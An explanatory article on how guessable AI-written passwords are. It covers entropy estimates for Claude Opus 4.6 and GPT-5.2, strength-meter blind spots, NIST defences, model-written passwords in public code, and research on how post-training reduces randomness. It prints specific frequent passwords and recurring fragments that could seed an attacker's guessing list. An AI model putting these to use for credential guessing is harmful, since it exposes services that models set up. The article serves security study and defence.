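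The 95% range for the favourite's true share, 24% to 50%, corresponds to between 1.0 and 2.1 bits.

People's own passwords are much harder to guess by this standard. Clements cites Joseph Bonneau's analysis of more than 65 million Yahoo passwords, in which an attacker has to try up to about 50,000 guesses per account to crack a quarter of the accounts. A single guess cracks more than a third of Claude's passwords, assuming the attacker knows they came from this model, with this prompt and these settings.

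No password is clearly the most common in GPT-5.2's list, so the list doesn't give a useful min-entropy directly. The only repeated password appeared twice, or 4% of the time, but with thousands of possible passwords, one can easily appear twice by luck. Counting matches gives a safer estimate.

### Matching passwords: collision entropy

Suppose two people send a model the same request. The chance that they get the same password is the sum of the squared probabilities of all its passwords, since both have to get the first, or both the second, and so on. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) uses this collision probability to decide which tokens a sampler should keep. Written in bits, it becomes the collision entropy:

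$$H_2 = -\log_2 \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Collision entropy lies between the min-entropy and the Shannon entropy, and the three are equal only if every possible password is equally likely. Squaring each password's probability gives frequent passwords extra weight, so even many rare passwords hardly change the result.

A sample of 50 passwords makes 1,225 pairs, few enough to count the matches directly. In Claude's list, the most common password appears 18 times, which gives 153 matching pairs (18 × 17 / 2), and three other passwords appear twice, adding one pair each. The total of 156 matches gives a collision probability of 12.7% and a collision entropy of about 3.0 bits. The 95% range for the entropy is roughly 2 to 4 bits, mostly because the sample gives only a rough estimate of how often Claude produces its most common password.

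Without the favourite, the other 32 passwords form 496 pairs with three matches, or about 7.4 bits. Whether a password is the favourite contributes 0.94 bits, and the 64% of passwords that aren't the favourite each add at least 7.4 more. This gives a lower bound of about 5.7 bits for Claude's Shannon entropy, which is better than the 4.02 bits from the whole sample. Together with the upper bound from the character counts, it puts the entropy between about 6 and 29 bits, and a sample of fifty passwords can't narrow that range much further.

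The GPT-5.2 list has one match in 1,225 pairs, which suggests a collision entropy of about 10 bits. A single match is very weak evidence, though. Samples of this size could plausibly average anywhere from one match per 40 samples to five or six matches per sample, so the 95% range is about 8 to 16 bits. GitGuardian collected 200 passwords per model, probably with a different prompt, and found no repeats for the GPT-5 models. Finding no match among the 19,900 pairs in a sample of that size suggests about 13 bits or more.

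The same count gives a rough upper limit on the probability of GPT-5.2's most likely password. If a password has probability $p$, two samples will both be that password with probability $p^2$, so $p$ can't exceed the square root of the collision probability. This limit is about 3% on the best estimate and 7% at the pessimistic end of the range, so the min-entropy is at least about 4 bits. GPT-5.2's passwords are much harder to guess on the first attempt than Claude's, but still far easier than randomly generated ones.

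The match also shows that the 20-bit figure shouldn't be read as a million equally likely passwords. If GPT-5.2 were equally likely to produce any of 2²⁰ passwords, only about one in 860 samples of 50 passwords would contain a match.

### A list of thirty guesses: the Good–Turing estimate

An attacker who has collected the 50 Claude passwords has a list of 30 different guesses. The useful figure is the share of new passwords that would be on this list. Checking the original 50 against the list would give 100%, because the list came from them.

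The Good–Turing estimate uses the passwords that appeared exactly once. If you remove one password from the sample of 50, you will find it among the other 49 only if it appeared at least twice. Doing this for each password in turn gives 26 misses, so about 52% of new passwords should be ones the attacker hasn't seen. The other 48% should already be on the attacker's list. The 95% range is wide, at roughly 31% to 65%.

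Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, built a related method for leaked passwords. It estimates the share of passwords that an attacker who knows how often people choose each one would crack within any given number of guesses, called the guessing curve. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the password distribution and needs only independent samples, which Irregular's separate conversations provide.

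They split a sample at random, make a list of guesses from one part and measure what share of the passwords in the other part it catches. When the list runs out, that share levels off at about one minus the share of passwords seen only once, which is the same 48% for Claude. Their paper also shows that raw counts can mislead. If a source picked evenly among 2⁵⁶ passwords and someone collected 2³³ of them, the counts would suggest that 2³³ guesses crack every password, when they would actually crack one in 8 million.

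A simple version of the split uses the first 25 passwords on Claude's list to guess the other 25. The first half contains 14 different passwords, which match 7 of the 25 in the second half, or 28%. All seven are copies of the most common password. The result is lower than 48% because the list is half as long, and because two of the repeated passwords appear twice each, both times in the second half.

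A longer list of a model's passwords will include more of the ones it writes next. Only 35% of GitGuardian's 200 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique. Even if each of those appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the model's next password is already on the list would be 65%.

The estimate also counts only exact matches, so it understates what an attacker could do with the patterns. An attacker who notices that many of the passwords are near-copies of the most common one can add other variations to the list. Blocki and Liu similarly add guesses from a password-cracking model when their list runs out.

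GPT-5.2's list matches a much smaller share of new passwords. Forty-eight of the model's 50 passwords appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 4% of new ones are already on the list, with a 95% range of about 0% to 12%. An attacker would need a much longer list, or a program that generates passwords in GPT-5.2's style.

### How a high average hides an easy guess

Even if the Shannon entropy of Claude's passwords were exactly 27 bits, an attacker's first guess could succeed more than a third of the time, for the same reason as with the source that returns a fixed password half the time.

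To match Claude more closely, let the fixed password appear 36% of the time, and let the source otherwise pick evenly from 2⁴⁰ others, about a trillion. Its Shannon entropy is then

$$H = 0.94 + 0.64 \times 40 \approx 26.5 \text{ bits}.$$

A source that picked evenly from about 100 million passwords would have the same Shannon entropy as the lopsided source, but its collision entropy and min-entropy would both equal its Shannon entropy. The lopsided source has a collision entropy of only 2.9 bits and a min-entropy of 1.5 bits, close to Claude's.

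Shannon entropy can also understate how hard some passwords are to guess. An attacker with enough computing power can find every password from the even source within 100 million guesses. The same number of guesses against the lopsided source would find the fixed password and almost none of the others, which would each take half a trillion guesses on average. Irregular concludes from 20 bits of entropy that about a million guesses would find a GPT-5.2 password. That conversion works for evenly chosen passwords, but when the choice is uneven, some passwords take far fewer guesses and others far more.

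### Which figure to use

How guessable the passwords are depends on what the attacker can do. In this table, the ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals, and all the figures except the 27 and 20 bits come from recounting the printed lists.

| Question | Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the best single guess to succeed? | Min-entropy | 1.5 bits (1.0–2.1) | at least about 4 bits |
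| How likely are two users to get the same password? | Collision entropy | 3.0 bits (2–4) | 10 bits (8–16) |
| What share of new passwords is among the 50 collected? | Good–Turing estimate | 48% (31–65%) | 4% (0–12%) |
| How unpredictable is a password on average? | Shannon entropy | 27 bits, more likely too high than too low | 20 bits, from one password |

For a website that locks an account after a few wrong passwords, the first row matters most, followed by the third. Shannon entropy is the natural measure for comparing a model with a random generator's 98 bits, but it doesn't determine how many guesses an offline attacker needs. That number depends on the attacker's whole guessing curve, and 50 passwords show only the start of it.

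Irregular's two estimates come from different models, settings and methods, so they don't form a single range of "20 to 27 bits" for AI-written passwords. The 27 bits describe Claude passwords of 14 to 16 characters at a temperature of 0.7, and come from counting characters as if they were independent. The 20 bits describe one 20-character GPT-5.2 password, probably at a temperature of 1, and come from the model's own probabilities. Collision entropy can be calculated from the printed lists for both models with the same prompt and temperature. It is about 10 bits for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Claude, which makes Claude the weaker of the two by that measure, whereas comparing Irregular's estimates directly would suggest the opposite.

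## Why strength meters rate these passwords highly

A strength meter is a program that estimates how hard a password would be to guess. Irregular gave one of Claude's 16-character passwords to several of them. KeePass, a free password manager with a built-in meter, rated it at around 100 bits. Dropbox's *zxcvbn*, an open-source meter for sign-up forms, estimated that cracking it would take "centuries". Both results follow from how the meters work. The password Claude produces most often, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, is a good example because it passes every check they contain.

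### Length times character set

The simplest meters use only a password's length and the kinds of character in it. If a password has $n$ characters, and the kinds it uses add up to $c$ possible characters, the estimate is

$$n \log_2 c .$$

The password Claude generates most often has 16 characters and uses capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols, so $c$ is 94, the number of characters a standard keyboard can type. Its score is 16 × 6.55, or about 105 bits, the same as for `P@ssw0rdP@ssw0rd`.

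In *zxcvbn*, the post that introduced the Dropbox meter, Wheeler (2012) calls this formula naive because it is accurate only for characters picked at random. Almasi and Knottenbelt (2025) make the same criticism in *Five Word Password Composition Policy*, using the passwords `8zm!U6gNL%` and `p4$sW0rd1!`. The formula rates them equally, although the second is the word "password" with predictable changes.

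### Searching for patterns

Better meters try to find such changes. KeePass has one of these, and its code is public. Debian's *QualityEstimation.cs*, a copy of the relevant file from KeePass 2.60, shows the calculation. The program searches the password for parts that an attacker could guess cheaply:

- popular passwords, including versions with lookalike characters such as `@` for `a`
- runs of three or more characters that occur twice
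- numbers with three or more digits
- sequences that go up or down in even steps, such as `abcd` or `aceg`

The program assigns each part a number of bits. It tries different ways of dividing the password into these parts and single characters, and reports the lowest total.

Claude's favourite contains no repeated run, long number or even sequence. Unless a fragment of it happens to be on the list of popular passwords, KeePass has to price it one character at a time. It has four capitals, four lowercase letters, four digits and four symbols. A letter costs log₂ 26 bits, a digit log₂ 10 and a symbol log₂ 33 (KeePass counts the space as a symbol), so the characters cost

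$$4 \times (4.70 + 4.70 + 3.32 + 5.04) \approx 71 \text{ bits}.$$

KeePass then adds bits for the order of the character types. With four types in equal numbers, this adds 2 bits per character, or 32 bits for the whole password. This brings the total to 103.1 bits, which the program rounds up to 104.

The meter counts those 32 bits for the order of character types, which is completely regular: capital, digit, symbol, lowercase letter, four times in a row. GitGuardian found the same repeating order, with slight variations, in nearly all of the 40 models it tested. An attacker who knows the order doesn't have to guess the type of each character.

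KeePass also counts fewer bits for a character that has already appeared in the password. Random passwords often lose a few bits this way because they contain repeats, which the models tend to avoid. For example, a typical 16-character random password drawn from Irregular's 70-character alphabet has six capitals, six lowercase letters (one of them used twice), two digits and two symbols. The same calculation gives it 99 bits after rounding up, so KeePass would rate a typical password from a good generator slightly below the one Claude produces most often.

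The Dropbox meter uses much larger lists. It searches for 30,000 common passwords, names from the US census, and popular English words from Wikipedia, television and films, along with dates, repeats, sequences and keyboard runs such as `qwertyuiop`. It assumes that an attacker must guess whatever is left by brute force, trying every combination, and counts ten guesses for each of those characters. This estimate is deliberately low, since even a random digit takes up to ten guesses and a random letter takes more.

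If Dropbox's meter treats the whole of Claude's most frequent password as brute force, its estimate is 10¹⁶ guesses, or about 53 bits. That is only half the number of bits KeePass gives, but it still gets the top score of 4 out of 4, which starts at 10¹⁰ guesses. The meter also converts guesses into time at four assumed speeds. At the three slower speeds, 10¹⁶ guesses would take centuries. At the fastest, ten billion guesses a second, they would take about 12 days.

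Pattern searches catch some passwords that models write. One coding agent in Irregular's tests set a database password to `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`, which contains a year and the word "secure" with 3s for the letter e. Kaspersky's guessing algorithm also rejected most of the passwords from Llama and DeepSeek. But the password Claude writes most often contains nothing from the lists that pattern searches use. Those lists aren't complete even for human passwords. Almasi and Knottenbelt report that the Dropbox meter gives `girlsruledaworld` its top score.

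### What a single string can't show

Neither kind of meter has information about where a password came from. A user named Pandit (2016) wrote on the KeePass forum about wanting passwords with "the highest possible quality bits". Another user replied that all passwords from the same generator settings have the same quality. The displayed scores differ only because the meter estimates each one from a single sample, "without any knowledge of the generation method", and they aren't a good reason to keep one password over another. Choosing by score would do slight harm, because KeePass's formula favours strings with no repeats and an even mix of character types, which is how the models' passwords look.

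A low score is more informative than a high one, which means only that the meter's lists and rules found no match. A low score means the password matches something attackers already try early, and this matters however the password was created. Oesch and Ruoti found that even password managers occasionally generate short passwords that are weak. A small share of the generated passwords under 10 characters could be guessed in an online attack, and a small share of those under 18 characters in an offline attack.

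A meter could check for the models' patterns, and GitGuardian's Markov chains of character statistics come close to doing this. The chain that combined all 40 models rated a new model-written password, on average, half as unexpected as a random string. The Dropbox meter also lets a website supply its own list of words to penalise, so a site could add fragments such as `7$kL9#m`. Someone would have to collect samples from each new model and update the list regularly, since each model may produce different common fragments.

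### From guesses to time

The time an attack takes depends on whether the attacker has to use the login page or has stolen the site's file of password hashes. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the attacker hashes one guess after another and looks for a match. Fast hash functions such as MD5 allow billions of guesses a second, while slow ones such as bcrypt are designed to make each guess take longer.

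The table compares two estimates of the number of guesses needed to find a password. Irregular's estimate of 20 bits for a GPT-5.2 password corresponds to about a million guesses, while the Dropbox meter estimates 10¹⁶ guesses for a 16-character string with no recognised pattern. The guessing speeds are Dropbox's assumptions, except in the first row.

| Attack | Guesses | Time for a million guesses | Time for 10¹⁶ guesses |
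|---|---|---|---|
| Login page, strict limit | 10 an hour | 12 years | 100 billion years |
| Login page, looser limit | 100 an hour | 14 months | 11 billion years |
| Login page, no limit | 10 a second | 29 hours | 32 million years |
| Stolen file, slow hash | 10,000 a second | under 2 minutes | 32,000 years |
| Stolen file, fast hash | 10 billion a second | 0.1 milliseconds | 12 days |

Measurements on real hardware give similar results. Almasi and Knottenbelt list times for trying 500,000 words on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It took almost no time with MD5, a tenth of a second with PBKDF2, a minute with scrypt and four minutes with bcrypt. A million guesses would take twice as long, which is only eight minutes even with bcrypt at the settings they tested. A slow hash therefore does little to protect a password that is among the first million guesses, although it makes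 an enormous difference when there are 10¹⁶ possibilities.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's co-founder, told Sky News that even old computers can crack AI-generated passwords in a relatively short time. The table supports this for stolen files. A footnote in Irregular's study limits its claim of "seconds" to simple hash functions with no cap on attempts. The claim also assumes that the attacker has a list of the model's likely passwords in roughly the right order. Irregular didn't build such a list or crack anything with one.

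For login pages, the times in the table can greatly overstate how long an attack takes. Trying all one million guesses at ten an hour takes twelve years, but an attacker starts with the most likely password. Against Claude's passwords from Irregular's prompt, the first attempt succeeds more than a third of the time, which no limit on attempts can prevent.

### What NIST's rules would catch

Many websites require a mixture of character types, and the models' passwords meet this requirement more reliably than random ones. All 50 passwords in Irregular's Claude list contain a capital, a lowercase letter, a digit and a symbol, and so do all 50 in the GPT-5.2 list, whereas about 22% of random 16-character passwords from Irregular's alphabet lack at least one type. (Password managers usually get round this by forcing in one character of each type.)

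NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US standard for logins, forbid such composition rules. They require at least 15 characters if the password is the only protection, and at least 8 if the user also has to prove their identity another way. These minimums don't rule out most of the models' passwords either, since 45 of Claude's 50 and all of GPT-5.2's have at least 15 characters.

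The blocklist rule could stop some of them. When a user sets a password, the site has to compare it with a list of "commonly used, expected, or compromised" passwords and refuse any match. The password Claude generated most often fits that description now that Irregular has published it. Blocking it would remove the biggest risk, because among the other 32 passwords, the most common appeared only twice, or about 6%.

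But NIST specifies that the site compares the whole password, not parts of it, with its blocklist. A blocklist containing `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` would still allow `G7$kL9#mW2&xQ4!p`, and a user who asks the chatbot for a replacement may well get a near-copy like this. By the Good–Turing estimate, blocking every password Irregular published would catch about half of Claude's new passwords from the same prompt, but very few of GPT-5.2's.

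NIST also advises against extremely long blocklists. Blocklists are meant to stop online guessing, and a site that follows the guidelines disables a password after at most 100 failed attempts in a row, so a list only has to cover what an attacker is likely to try within that limit. This works for GPT-5.2 because each of its passwords is rare. With Claude, an attacker could try all 30 different passwords on Irregular's list and still have up to 70 attempts left.

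Stolen password files need other defences. NIST's guidelines require a slow hash and a salt, a random value that the site stores with each password and includes in the hash. The salt forces an attacker to go through the list of likely passwords again for every account, but this takes little time if the list is short. NIST also recommends a further step that uses a secret key, which the site stores separately. As long as the key stays secret, an attacker with only the password file can't test guesses, so this step protects even the password Claude generates most often.

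None of these checks apply when a coding agent writes a database password into a configuration file, because the password never goes through a sign-up form.

### When an attacker could use the weakness

All of this assumes that the attacker suspects a language model wrote the password and has some idea which model. Trying the password Claude generates most often on strangers' accounts would rarely work. In GitGuardian's sample of 34 million passwords from GitHub, 7,951 looked like they came from Anthropic's models. If a website's users had the same proportion, and every one of those passwords came from Opus 4.6 with Irregular's exact prompt, one attempt per account would open about one account in 12,000. The actual success rate would be lower because the passwords would come from several Claude models and many different prompts.

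An attacker has much better odds against a single service that Claude is known to have set up. Irregular describes this as a hidden weakness in AI-built services, because an attacker who suspects that a particular model wrote the code could try that model's typical passwords. Finding one of those passwords in a public file can suggest which model wrote the rest of the project.

### Model-written passwords in public code

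Irregular searched GitHub for `K7#mP9`, which often begins passwords from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and for `k9#vL`, which is common in passwords from Gemini 3. The searches returned dozens of results, including test code and setup instructions. Sky News reported 113 results for a similar Claude fragment, `K9#mP`, and 14 for `k9#vL`.

Chance can't explain 113 results. About one in 140 million random 16-character passwords from the 70-character alphabet contains `K9#mP`, so 113 matches would take roughly 16 billion passwords. Copies of the same file may have raised the count, though. Passwords in tests and tutorials often protect nothing, and Sky News describes most of the results as innocent.

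Coding agents also write passwords without symbols, and these searches would miss them. Irregular gives an example from a database setup, `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`, and GitGuardian quotes a database password it found on GitHub, `Kx9mP2vQ8nR5tY7w`. Both contain `9mP2v`. Two random strings of 16 letters and digits would share a run of five characters about once in six million pairs.

GitGuardian's larger, later scan of GitHub flagged about 28,000 passwords as model-written. They appeared at a rate of around 1,500 a week, and Anthropic, Qwen and Google models accounted for 63% of them. Most were in JSON data files, but about 1,800 `.env` files, which hold programs' private settings, contained at least one. Some passwords were for connecting to databases or web services, and others were defaults for automatically created servers.

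The true number could be higher or lower. GitGuardian set strict thresholds and left out xAI's models, whose passwords look too much like human ones, so the scan must have missed some. But GitGuardian doesn't report how often its method flags a password that no model wrote, and an error rate of one in 2,000 would produce 17,000 false matches among the 34 million passwords it checked. There is also little independent confirmation. Of the 8,700 commits (saved code changes) with a password that looked like one from an Anthropic model, only 41 listed Claude as a co-author, although Claude adds that line only when it makes the commit itself, and users can turn it off.

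GitGuardian has a commercial reason to stress the problem, yet it concludes that model-written passwords are "not widespread". Neither search shows how many working systems are exposed. Anyone can already read a password in a public file, so its owner has to replace it whether or not it is predictable. Predictability matters most for passwords in private code and on running servers, which neither company's search covered.

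## Finding the cause: training text and post-training

Irregular says the passwords are weak because language models are "optimized to produce predictable, plausible outputs". McDaniel gives the same root cause in *The Bot Left a Fingerprint*, GitGuardian's account of its 40-model sample. But any of 70¹⁶ strings would be a plausible random password, so something else must lead the models to write so few of them.

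Language models may write guessable passwords because of the text they learned from, which contains passwords that people made up and numbers that people called random. Another possible cause is post-training, the later training on example answers, preferences or rewards that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Nearly all the evidence for distinguishing between these causes comes from asking models to give random numbers or choose from a short list, rather than to write passwords.

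### Prediction alone doesn't create a favourite

A language model first learns by predicting existing text. At each step, its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

Suppose the training text consisted of passwords from a generator that picks each character uniformly at random from a set of 70. A model that gave each character a probability of 1/70 would have a loss of 6.13 bits per character. A model that gave `G` a probability of one half, and spread the other half evenly over the rest, would have a loss of only 1 bit when `G` came up but 7.11 bits for any other character. Since `G` would come up on average once in 70 characters, the model's average loss would be 7.02 bits. Training reduces the average loss, so it would lower the probability that the second model gives `G`.

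This holds for any source. If the true frequencies are $p$ and the model's probabilities are $q$, the average penalty is

$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $H(p)$ is the Shannon entropy of the source and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the source. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The best possible predictor is therefore exactly as varied as the text it predicts.

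Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved that a model close to this optimum can't be much narrower than its source. They measure variety by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent draws match, and show that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

with the divergence in natural-logarithm units. In Irregular's list, the first characters of Claude's passwords have a collision probability of about 0.33, compared with 0.014 for an even draw from 70. By this bound, a model whose average penalty on random characters came within 0.14 bits of the minimum couldn't be that lopsided.

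They also trained four small assistant models on people's answers to large opinion surveys. Before the training, three of the four repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents, by the median ratio. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. In writing short programs, some of the models started out more varied than human programmers, and training reduced their variety towards the human level. Further training on examples therefore makes a model's answers about as varied as the examples, and doesn't by itself narrow them.

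In the experiments below, base models, which are trained only to predict text, usually have the least uneven output. If prediction were what made passwords guessable, base models' passwords would be the easiest to guess.

### What training text teaches about randomness

Real training text includes passwords that didn't come from a good generator. Someone who writes "choose a strong password, such as" on a web page may well type the example by hand, and other pages may copy it. A perfect predictor of such pages would reproduce the writers' habits and give a high probability to examples that had been copied often.

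Language models do pick up password habits from ordinary text. *PassGPT+* (2026) compares a model trained from scratch on leaked passwords alone with one first trained on general text. The second guesses leaked passwords significantly better because it has already learned some of the regularities in passwords that people choose. However, those are passwords like the ones in the RockYou leak, and a string such as `vQ7!mZ2#tL9@pR4$` is a different kind of password.

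The patterns in that genre resemble the ones people produce when they try to be random. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across that experiment and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. When another group was asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% said 27. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous. Zero and 1 are at one end of the range, 5 is in the middle, and the even numbers and the multiples of 3 form obvious groups, so 7 is the only digit left.

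The models' passwords show a similar preference. In a recount of Irregular's lists, all 50 GPT-5.2 passwords contain a 7, and so do 48 of Claude's. None of the 150 passwords from the three models contains a zero. If all 70 characters were equally likely, the chance of seeing no zeros would be below one in 10¹⁴.

The passwords also contain almost no vowels. Ten of the 70 characters are vowels, so a random 16-character password has 2.3 of them on average. The 150 printed passwords contain only one in total, the `u` in Gemini's `K#7v!mP92$zQ&u6L`. A string without vowels can't contain anything that reads like a word, so it looks more random to a person, as does a string without repeated characters.

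Nobody has traced these habits to particular text, so it isn't known whether the models copied them from people. A model could have learned to leave out zeros from the output of password generators, many of which offer to exclude characters that are easy to confuse, such as `0` and `O`. Irregular's suggestion that Claude avoids repeats because they look less random is also a conjecture.

Irregular's Markdown explanation for the missing asterisk is weaker. Claude's 50 passwords contain only five different symbols (`$`, `#`, `&`, `!` and `@`). The percent sign and the caret are also missing, though neither has a use in standard Markdown, so the missing asterisk hardly needs its own explanation. Asking for the password inside a code block, where asterisks have no special meaning, would test Irregular's explanation, but Irregular doesn't report trying this.

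Changing the language of the request gives better evidence that models learn these habits from their training text. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, 100 times for each combination of model, language, range and temperature. The answers differed significantly between models and between languages. The same model with the same sampler had different habits in different languages, as one would expect if it had learned them from the text in each. Coronado-Blázquez draws that conclusion without examining the training data. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and often ended by simply picking a number, citing well-known choices such as 42 or 73.

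Models from different companies also share fragments of passwords. McDaniel reports that the pair `L2` appeared in passwords from 10 of the 11 providers, on average in 27% of passwords, which is 114 times the rate expected by chance. The companies could have trained their models on the same web pages, or on text that other companies' models wrote. McDaniel doesn't try to distinguish between these explanations.

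Some of the bias doesn't seem to come from remembered text. When Gu and colleagues asked models to pick evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up". When the researchers changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favoured "left" and "right". Since the words were the same, a bias toward particular words can't explain the change. The models' choices partly depended on which words were near the middle of the list. "Please generate a password" contains no list, but if a request lists the permitted symbols, their order might affect which ones the model uses.

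### Assistants choose less evenly than their base models

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers to example requests. Developers then often train it on the preferences of people or other models, who compare answers, so that it becomes more likely to give the better-rated kind. A third step may reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

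West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested how post-training affects randomness by giving the same tasks to a base model and four assistants built from it. They used Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. Meta made one of the assistants, and the other three followed a public recipe called Tulu 3. Of those three, one had only the supervised fine-tuning, one also had preference training, and one had the whole sequence. Each model came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

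West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and repeated the request until they had 1,500 valid answers. A fair source would give each number about 136 times. The base models were noticeably uneven, but the assistants were at least about ten times further from even by the chi-squared measure, which adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected counts. The assistants strongly favoured 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. Of the four assistants, the one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone was the closest to even.

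Seven was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems in this case to have strengthened an existing preference. The larger models' answers were less evenly distributed than those of the smaller ones.

In a second experiment, West and Potts asked each model for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in one answer and counted the repeats. This is closer to password writing, because the model could see what it had already produced. Three repeats was the most common result for both base models, as it is for truly random sequences. For every assistant, the most common result was no repeats, which happens in only about one random sequence in 650, by the same calculation as for passwords without repeated characters.

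Claude's passwords show this habit, since none of them uses a character twice. The habit can hide other problems, because a model that never repeats itself uses nearly every number once per sequence, which evens out the totals. By the chi-squared measure, the three larger Tulu assistants were more even than their own base model in this experiment. But anyone who knows the habit and has seen nine of the numbers has only two to choose between for the tenth.

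Answer counts depend on both the model's probabilities and the sampler. Gu and colleagues read the probabilities directly for two pairs of open models, with the assistants' written reasoning switched off. For the task of choosing a digit from 0 to 9 with each equally likely, they recorded the probability of each digit as the first token of the answer. The entropies in this table are calculated from their published probabilities.

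| Model | Probability of the likeliest digit | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| An even choice | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 3.26 bits |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66% | 1.09 bits |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 13.6% | 3.27 bits |
| OLMo-3 7B, post-trained | 69% | 1.46 bits |

The base models lost almost no entropy. If every digit of a 16-digit code from a post-trained Qwen3-8B were as unevenly distributed as the first, the code would have about 17 bits of entropy instead of 53.

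Ansari found the same change in all 15 pairs measured, which makes it less likely that the first two were unusual. For each model, Ansari calculated the exact probability of every whole number in a range from the probabilities of the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model stops there. Ansari then measured unevenness by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. It runs from 0 to just under 1.

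For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of OLMo-2 7B had a distance of 0.063 from an even distribution, which is close to even. Its assistant version had a distance of 0.520. The smallest increase between versions was in SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was in Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, which is about the maximum possible with 30 numbers. Gemma's assistant version answered 17 with a probability above 99.9%.

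Ansari's results also show that models began avoiding endpoints before post-training, but avoided round numbers only after it. Base models gave 1 or the top number 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between, and the assistants almost never gave either. Base models did not avoid round numbers, whereas the assistants gave multiples of 10 only 6% as often as uniform random choice would in the range up to 30, and almost never in the range up to 100.

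Base models need a different prompt because they continue text instead of answering requests. Ansari gave them two worked examples followed by the real question, and made the assistants begin their replies with "Answer: ", so that both kinds of model had to produce a number next. The comparison is reasonably fair but not exact, since the examples might make a base model's choices more even.

Most of these models are small. Larger and more recent assistants have the same problem, but their developers don't release base versions to compare them with. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 assistants, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, by asking for one random number at a time. Ten of the 11 failed to match any of the 15 probability distributions in the test.

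### The damage builds up stage by stage

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which part of post-training matters, or even whether the kind of training matters rather than the amount, because the assistant has had more training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) investigated both questions in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

Their main test has five tasks: an even choice from five options, a fair coin, a choice between two options in a 70:30 ratio, and two uneven choices from five options. They gave a model each task 200 times and calculated the total variation distance between its answers and the target distribution. An average error of 0.2 means that, on average, a fifth of the answers would have to change to match the target.

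The OLMo-2 models suit this test because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released a version from every stage of training. The error rose with each stage.

| OLMo-2 version | What the model learned from at this stage | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General text | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 0.321 |
| After preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
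| After reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers a program can check | 0.442 |

About 40% of the total increase came during supervised fine-tuning, and slightly more came during preference training. The last stage added the least. Each stage started from the model the previous one produced, so these figures don't measure what any stage would do alone.

Jang and colleagues tested whether extra training of any kind causes the problem. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on trillions of tokens, but not on instructions and answers. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203, while the assistant built from the same base had an error of 0.540. The cause was therefore training to follow instructions, or something that came with it, rather than training on more text.

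Jang and colleagues then varied the amount of assistant training directly. They took the difference between the weights (parameters) of an assistant and those of its base model, and added 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or 125% of that difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning showed the same trend. This is the strongest evidence that the change in the weights causes the narrowing, because the prompt stayed the same throughout and so can't explain the trend.

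GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was one of the finished assistants tested, and it gave certain answers far more often than others. When prompted 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and for a random letter, it returned `G` in 47%.

Claude's most frequent password begins with the same letter, `G`, but this is probably a coincidence. Only two of the 50 passwords from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI developed after GPT-4o, contain a capital `G`. A model's choice of a single random letter may be a poor predictor of the letters it puts in a password.

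Other research also finds no single stage responsible. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three kinds of post-training. The Think line lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning and the Instruct line during preference training, although both ended up at a similar level. When and how sharply variety fell correlated with the composition of the training data. Variety here means how much ordinary written answers differ from each other, which isn't the same as choosing evenly, but the result fits the idea that the content of the data matters more than the training method.

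### Do raters reward the typical answer?

One explanation for the narrowing is that people who compare answers prefer familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. If only correctness affected the helpfulness ratings, an answer's typicality would make no difference to them.

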